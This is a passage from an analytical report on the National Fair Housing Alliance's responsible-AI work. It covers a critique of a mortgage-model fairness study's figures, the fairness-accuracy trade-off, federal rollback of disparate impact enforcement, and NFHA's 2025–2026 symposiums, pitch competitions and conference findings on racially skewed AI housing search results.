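The pricing results are weaker still. These models predicted a loan's interest rate, and the study measured fairness by dividing the gap between two groups' average rates by how widely rates vary. In the national linear model, this measure fell from 0.30 to 0.20, or by 33%. The report's table gives 50% because FairPlay divided the change by the new value instead of the old one. Calculated correctly, the measure fell by 22% in the other national model and 27% in the linear model for Los Angeles, and did not change in the nonlinear one there.

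NFHA has not been consistent about these numbers either. The executive summary puts the reduction in pricing gaps at "upwards of 20 percent", a later passage at 15 percent or higher, and the conclusion at more than 13 percent for underwriting and pricing together. Rice (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence is Necessary for Promoting Inclusive Economic Growth*, wrote "over 20 percent". The lab's summary in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Publications* gives "up to 20%", which makes 20 percent the maximum rather than the minimum.

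Merrill and colleagues make more cautious claims than the publicity does. They say the pricing models are hard to interpret, partly because mortgage rates follow the ten-year US Treasury yield, which was not in the data. They also note that they knew almost nothing about the borrowers beyond credit score and debt relative to income, and the latter was missing for 59% of records. About one in twelve of the lenders' reports appeared more than once because the merging process had matched them to several loans, and the team could not work out how to correct for this.

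They reply that the gaps in the data may have held the method back. They write that in other work, adding rejected applications had produced models that were both fairer and more accurate. They considered adding rejected applications from the public mortgage data but found that these lacked essential information for the years in question. They recommend repeating the study with better data, including rejected applications, offers that borrowers did not take up, and economic conditions at the time. This is a reasonable argument for running the larger study, but it cannot replace that study's results.

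### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Lenders often argue that a fairer model must be less accurate, and that they should not have to accept the loss of accuracy. Akinwumi said in the April release that they often wrongly use this trade-off to justify not searching for less discriminatory models. Saleh argued, much as he had at the 2022 webinar, that lenders can train a model for both fairness and accuracy.

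The study supports a limited version of their view. Many different models can predict defaults about equally well, because their inputs overlap and can partly replace one another. Ordinary training picks one of these models without regard to fairness, so a developer who looks for a fairer one may find it with little or no loss of accuracy. Schmidt of SolasAI also told the Senate that such models can have similar or equal predictive power. But Merrill and colleagues found that beyond a certain point their underwriting models became less accurate as they became fairer, which is the trade-off lenders describe.

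One reason is that recorded default rates differ between groups. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) covers about 39 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of white and 1.8% of Asian borrowers. A model that predicts these outcomes well will tend to give the groups different scores, and forcing the scores to match exactly would mean discarding some of the information behind its predictions.

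Elzayn and colleagues compared six definitions of fairness and found that they led to markedly different conclusions about the mortgage market. Distribution matching aims at one of them, statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. Another, predictive parity, compares default rates among approved borrowers. A lender that brings approval rates closer by accepting more Black applicants with higher predicted risk may push those default rates further apart, and so look fairer by the first definition but less fair by the second. Theoretical work had already shown that a lender generally cannot satisfy several definitions at once, and Elzayn and colleagues concluded that every measure has significant drawbacks.

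NFHA's best response is that the records are a product of discrimination. In her written testimony, Rice argued that lenders had steered people of colour into predatory subprime loans, and that the debt collection that followed reflected those loans and not the borrowers' creditworthiness. If credit scores understate how reliable Black borrowers are, a model could rely on them less and lose little accuracy. The national nonlinear model fits this explanation, because the credit score's contribution to its predictions fell from 59% to 52% after matching. But the drop does not prove the scores were biased, because the penalty would reduce the weight of any input that separates the groups, even one that was a fair guide to risk.

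Schmidt pointed out that defining delinquency as 60 days behind, as FairPlay did, can shut out people with insecure incomes who would catch up within 90 days. A lender might therefore find a fairer model simply by changing what the model predicts. The study did not compare the two definitions.

### Race in training

Using race in a lending model is legally risky in the US, even when the aim is to help a protected group. Rice said that a model that includes race as a variable could be an example of disparate treatment. She added that the law does not require proof of prejudice or bad intent, so good motives alone would not protect a lender.

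Distribution matching falls between the clear cases. The finished model does not use an applicant's race, and it gives two applicants with identical data the same score. But the training software uses each past borrower's race, or an estimate of it, to shape the model. A lender could argue that it applies the same rule to every applicant and only chose one with a smaller disparity, as any search for a less discriminatory alternative involves. A rejected white applicant could answer that the lender considered race when setting the rule, and that the loan would have been approved under the ordinary model.

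The applicant might also look at which inputs gained weight. In the national nonlinear model, the contribution of the wholesale lending sales channel rose from about 1% to 6%, and the contribution of the number of housing units in the property rose from almost nothing to 4%. If these inputs helped because they are more common among some groups, they may partly substitute for race. Merrill and colleagues see the fairer models as only small variations on the ordinary ones and do not examine this possibility. In testimony, Rice recommends techniques that build fairness into training but leaves open whether a lender may use race only in training.

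NFHA later took a different approach. For a webinar on June 26, 2025, its *Introducing a Relational Framework for Less Discriminatory Alternative Search* (2025) described a "horizontal" search, with a case study in mortgage lending. The developer first compares different families of models for fairness, then fine-tunes the chosen one. NFHA presented this as practical for organisations with limited technical capacity. It may also carry less legal risk, since a lender could train each model in the ordinary way and use race only to compare the finished models. This work is not the larger repeat of the FairPlay study that Merrill and colleagues had recommended, and no such repeat is known.

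## The symposiums of 2025 and 2026

In January 2024, four regulators told NFHA's audience that existing law was enough to deal with discrimination by AI. By NFHA's next symposium, in April 2025, a new administration was abandoning the part of that law that matters most for algorithms.

### Federal policy since January 2025

*N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers* (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact to find lenders and others guilty of discrimination. Few lending models use race as an input, so an agency that pursues only disparate treatment will find little to object to in them. Such an agency also has little reason to ask whether a lender looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

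In September 2025 HUD extended the policy to the state agencies it funds to enforce fair housing law. According to Insider NJ's *Attorney General Davenport Sues Trump Administration*, which gives the states' side of the dispute, HUD barred them from pursuing disparate impact claims, even though many states provide this protection in their own law. *Managing New Fair Housing Risks Of AI Leasing Agents* (Rusovski, 2026) reports that civil rights groups filed comments in February 2026 against HUD's proposed rescission, most likely of its disparate impact rule. In August the government cut back special purpose credit programmes, which Barr had supported in his 2023 speech. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

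The statutes have not changed. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states on September 17, 2026, argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite an act of Congress by order, rule or memorandum. The argument is strongest in housing, where the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does.

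The government has left much of the enforcement to individuals. They can still sue, but Rice said in *More landlords and lenders are using AI* (2026) that it was "very hard" for a typical consumer to bring these complaints. Many AI tools are opaque, and a rejected applicant cannot inspect the lender's records as a bank examiner can.

NCSHA's *Washington Report* (2026), a bulletin from the association of state housing finance agencies, describes the AI framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 as the latest step in an effort to limit states' power to make their own AI rules. It says the effort has caused tension with some Republican governors. Some federal policy has increased oversight, however. Since March 3, 2026, Freddie Mac has required the companies that sell it mortgages or service them to show that they have procedures for managing AI risk and to document where they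 use AI.

### "AI in Government", April 2025

The 2025 symposium took place at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, almost certainly on April 29 and 30. The OCC (2025) listed remarks by its acting head at the symposium for April 29, and NFHA scheduled a pitch competition for April 30. NFHA told startups to expect an audience of more than 500, compared with the 150 to 200 people it had expected in 2024.

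The 2025 symposium was about how agencies could use AI safely and how companies that build AI for government could respect people's rights. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Responsible AI Symposium* (2025) lists 55 speakers and judges. Only three held federal office: Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller of the currency; Kristin Johnson, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission; and Glenn Ivey, a congressman from Maryland. In 2024, NFHA had announced eleven federal speakers out of 43. The 2025 list also included two senior state regulators, Adrienne Harris of New York and Christina Tetreault of California.

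The other speakers included Alondra Nelson, who had helped lead the White House's work on the AI Bill of Rights, and Maya Wiley, the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Staff from JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Fifth Third Bank, Zillow and VantageScore were also listed, as were staff from Cotality, formerly CoreLogic, which had supplied the data for the mortgage study.

Hood was away from Washington and sent a recording. In *AI in Financial Services*, Hood (2025) called financial inclusion "the civil rights challenge of our generation". He warned that AI models may pick up relationships among variables that people cannot see, and so unintentionally repeat historical discrimination. Like Barr and Hsu in 2024, he told banks to follow existing guidance on managing risk. He also wanted lenders to use data on rent payments and cash flow to reach more borrowers. As an example, he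 cited Project REACh, an OCC programme that brings banks and civil rights groups together, and said one of its pilots had led to more than 100,000 accounts for people without a credit score.

Hood said the OCC worked to ensure that banks follow fair housing and lending laws. He did not mention that month's executive order or disparate impact law, which is meant to address unintentional discrimination.

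NFHA scheduled a panel for 2:30 that afternoon on building AI expertise inside housing and financial regulators. The speakers, none of whom NFHA listed as working for a regulator, were Carol Evans, a civil rights lawyer; Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; Maureen Yap, who leads NFHA's work on fair lending policy; and Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings.

According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fortifying Fair Housing* (2025), the panel was to cover what staff need to know about algorithmic discrimination, automated valuation models and AI-driven marketing. It was also to discuss how agencies could train people to audit AI systems and assess their impact while keeping up ordinary civil rights enforcement. NFHA promised "concrete recommendations" on recruitment and staff development, training programmes and cooperation between agencies.

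Regulators had described this need at the first symposium, but by 2025 the agencies were shrinking. A bill before the U.S. Congress cites a February report by Bloomberg Law that the administration planned to cut half of HUD's staff. Advice on training specialists is of limited use to an agency that is losing the investigators those specialists would work with.

### "Zero Gap", March and April 2026

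NFHA held the third symposium, "Zero Gap: Aligning AI with Civil and Human Rights", at a Hilton hotel in Washington from March 30 to April 1, 2026. It cut the general ticket price from $600 to $325. In her welcome letter (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), Rice wrote that states were "stepping up" to protect rights, and that while "federal protections ebb and flow," communities were turning to state leaders and civil rights organisations.

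The first evening consisted of a screening of *Look Up Now: AI and the Future of Humanity*, a 2023 film series, followed by a discussion with its director, the actor Malik Yoba and others. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, as the next morning's keynote speaker. The last day was to include a briefing by Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

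Barr was the only serving federal regulator on the programme. Michael Hsu, who had spoken in 2024 as acting comptroller, had since left that post. NFHA paired him with Don Graves, a former deputy secretary of commerce, for a conversation on how AI could make banking safer and fairer. NFHA announced live streams of the Barr, Hsu and Davenport conversations, but only Barr's appears to have attracted press coverage.

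Barr remained on the Federal Reserve's board but was no longer its vice chair for supervision. His session with Marc Morial, the president of the National Urban League, was supposed to be about AI in capital markets, but the remarks in American Banker's *Fed's Barr* are almost entirely about deregulation. Barr said that weaker rules give "a little sugar high at first" and greater risk later. He said the CFPB, once a strong partner of the Federal Reserve, was "being gutted". American Banker reported that the bureau had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had stopped overseeing nonbank companies. Barr argued that if those companies escape supervision, banks will copy them and standards will fall everywhere.

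That matters for housing because many mortgage lenders are not banks, including Rocket, one of the symposium's sponsors. Barr called the CFPB the only agency that supervises such companies. That is roughly true at the federal level, but states also license and examine nonbank mortgage lenders. If the CFPB has withdrawn, the states are now their main supervisors.

NFHA gave New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, her own session with its general counsel, Janell Byrd-Chichester. The session was to cover how states were regulating AI "in the absence of comprehensive federal guidance", according to NFHA's *The State Perspectives* (2026). In December 2025, under Davenport's predecessor, New Jersey had adopted rules against disparate impact that cover housing and lending, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*. Two weeks before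 the symposium, Davenport and other attorneys general sued the Trump administration over HUD's restrictions on state agencies. New Jersey legislators have also introduced *NJ S4279*, a bill on automated decisions in mortgage lending and tenant screening.

Four weeks after the symposium, Davenport announced a renewed effort against housing discrimination. *Davenport says AG's office, Civil Rights Division will refocus* (Blackburn, 2026) describes cases of landlords who turned people away because of a criminal record or the source of their income. The cases were not about algorithms, and nothing connects the announcement to the symposium.

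The data centre panel took NFHA into a new area, asking whether the buildings that house AI's computers can help the communities around them. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Can Data Centers Add Value to Community & Economic Development Efforts?* (2026) cites tax revenue and technology jobs in favour of data centres, and noise, heavy energy and water use, and few permanent jobs against them. The panellists were Mike Turner, a county supervisor from Loudoun County, Virginia; Darija Cosic, who works on energy policy at Meta; Lili Gangas of the Kapor Foundation; and Chenise Anthony of the Fair Housing Council of Metropolitan Memphis. Turner and Gangas had discussed a possible compromise in February at a Brookings (2026) webinar on community benefit agreements, which are contracts in which a developer promises a neighbourhood specific benefits, such as jobs or money for local services.

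The corporate governance panel had speakers from Google, Zillow, Nationwide and the software company Box, along with Chancela Al-Mansour of the Housing Rights Center, a fair housing group. NFHA wanted them to discuss how companies could go beyond the legal minimum, which matters more as federal agencies enforce less. Nationwide was one of the insurers in NFHA's early discrimination settlements, so its place on the panel shows how far their relations have changed.

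NFHA thanked eleven sponsors in 2026, compared with seven logos in 2024. Six of the eleven had staff on the programme.

| Sponsor in 2026 | Staff on the programme |
|---|---|
| Nationwide | Shannon Terry, on the corporate governance panel |
| Zillow | Jennifer Butler, on the corporate governance panel |
| Google | Shanika Hope, on the corporate governance panel |
| Meta | Darija Cosic, on the data centre panel, and a director of AI policy |
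| Cotality | John Rogers, in conversation with Rice |
| JPMorgan Chase | A director of regulatory affairs for AI and data |
| Rocket, Truist, Airbnb, Bilt, National Association of Realtors | None listed |

The speakers from Box and Consumer Reports had no such connection. As in 2024, NFHA did not say whether any sponsor had paid for its place.

### The pitch competitions

In the 2025 and 2026 competitions, startups presented AI products to judges and an audience. Entrants got two free registrations, feedback and publicity. NFHA advertised a cash prize for its 2023 hackathon but not for these competitions.

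The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Pitch it! Power it! Perfect it!* (2025) describes two contests with six places each. One was for products that help government agencies run better or investigate discrimination, and the other was for products for the rental market, appraisals and financial services. A committee was to choose the finalists by how innovative, relevant, beneficial, ready to use and scalable their products were. Each contest had an Innovation Impact Award, and the audience voted for a Crowd Favorite.

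Citi, the fair housing group Open Communities and the Center for Government Excellence each provided a judge for the government contest. The judges for the housing contest came from FairPlay, Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California and the investor group Equity Angels. FairPlay's judge was John Merrill, who had also judged the hackathon.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Come Pitch AI Solutions that Align with Civil and Human Rights* (2026) lists Goby Homes, FairNow and Appraisal Insights as past winners. The one previous competition had three awards, so each company presumably won one.

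In 2026 NFHA offered up to twelve places again, but only five startups were due to compete: Epistamai, Infinityy, Keepingly, Pairgap and Walker Audit Intelligence. Each had ten minutes to present and five for questions. The judges were Gangas, Erwin Godoy of The Exponential Scout and Morgan Williams, a lawyer at NFHA. They were to choose a winner and a runner-up for the Innovation Impact Award, while the audience again voted for its favourite. No announcement of the winners has turned up.

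Goby Homes won the National Fair Housing Alliance's Innovation Impact Award in 2025, as the National Association of Realtors (2025) confirmed when it gave the company's founder, Terrence Nickelson, a separate award. The product is an online workspace where a home buyer, the agents, the lender and others can see who has to do what and get warnings of problems that could delay or prevent the sale. The company says it also aims to reduce bias. That is plausible if some buyers lose homes because nobody keeps them informed, but the company would need to show that the product narrows the gap in completed sales between groups of buyers, and the association cited no test of this.

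Infinityy makes an AI assistant that answers buyers' questions about a property and its neighbourhood at any hour. According to Infinityy's *What Does Responsible AI in Real Estate Actually Look Like?* (2026), the assistant works in more than 70 languages, offers guided virtual tours and refers buyers to the listing agent when it cannot answer. The company describes this as building in equity. These features could well help people who work long hours, speak little English or cannot travel to a viewing. They are not evidence that the assistant treats buyers of different races alike. Neighbourhoods are a sensitive subject because estate agents have long steered Black and white buyers to different areas. Fair housing groups test for steering by sending pairs of people with the same finances but different races to the same agent. Infinityy could test its assistant this way, but did not report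 doing so.

NFHA's rules did not require a fairness test. The 2026 criteria were innovative use of technology, relevance to the theme, potential benefit to society and a plan for selling the product. Unlike the hackathon teams, which had been told to measure racial bias in a model, a startup could win the pitch competition by describing a good purpose. NFHA said the competition would dispel the "myth" of an inherent trade-off between civil rights and innovation, but a product that nobody has tested for fairness cannot show whether that trade-off exists.

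### After the symposiums

No report, recommendations or commitments from either symposium have been found, including the recommendations NFHA promised from the 2025 panel on regulators' expertise. NFHA's account of the 2026 event, *2026 Responsible AI Symposium* (2026), has a list of topics and a recap video.

The turn to the states continued. NFHA scheduled a 90-minute webinar, *Where States Lead*, for state and local agencies on September 30, 2026, with Akinwumi and Byrd-Chichester among the speakers. It allots fifteen minutes to discrimination by AI and other technology, in which agencies were to learn how to get information about a system and work out who is accountable for it. This is close to the training that the 2025 panel had in mind for regulators, though fifteen minutes is only enough for an introduction. In October NFHA published its annual report on housing discrimination, the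 *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), with a chapter on AI that calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation".

NFHA's national conference in the summer of 2026 dealt with AI more concretely than the published symposium programmes did. The main account is by datawumi (2026), in the newsletter *Code, Community, and Environment*, which is probably Akinwumi's, judging by the name. In one workshop, the presenters showed the results of asking AI search tools where to live. When the user was a white person looking for a home in New Orleans, the tool suggested only affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods and left out historically Black ones of similar character. The tools also used words such as "diversity" only for Black users. Results from one city are weak evidence of a general pattern, but according to the newsletter, a recent study by NFHA's Responsible AI Lab found the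 same thing.

A panel on tenant screening warned of "algorithmic monoculture", in which landlords rely on a few companies' models. A renter wrongly rejected by one landlord can usually try another, but this helps much less if the next landlord uses the same model. The speakers favoured reporting only on-time rent payments, and judging applicants by the money going in and out of their bank accounts. They also wanted to keep bringing disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

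A 90-minute workshop on June 29 covered data centres. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Aligning AI Data Center Policy with Community Benefit and Affordability Goals* (2026) describes the workshop's aim as using fair housing and land-use law to prevent displacement and stop developers from passing costs on to residents. The conference's main example was Memphis, where a data centre's operator allegedly ran dozens of gas turbines without the reviews that the Clean Air Act requires. According to datawumi, emergency visits by children with breathing problems then rose in a historic Black neighbourhood, and some families moved away.

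The Washington Informer also reported more asthma and respiratory illness in South Memphis after the AI company xAI opened a data centre there in 2024. It added that a former power station had already left the area with coal ash and poor air. Neither account cites a study that separates the data centre's effects from the power station's, so the harm from the data centre is hard to measure.

Most of the remedies discussed at the conference were local, including enforcing zoning rules on noise and air pollution and negotiating community benefit agreements. A fair housing lawsuit would be harder, because a city will rarely say that it approved a polluting site beside a Black neighbourhood because of race. Residents would usually have to rely on a disparate impact claim instead.
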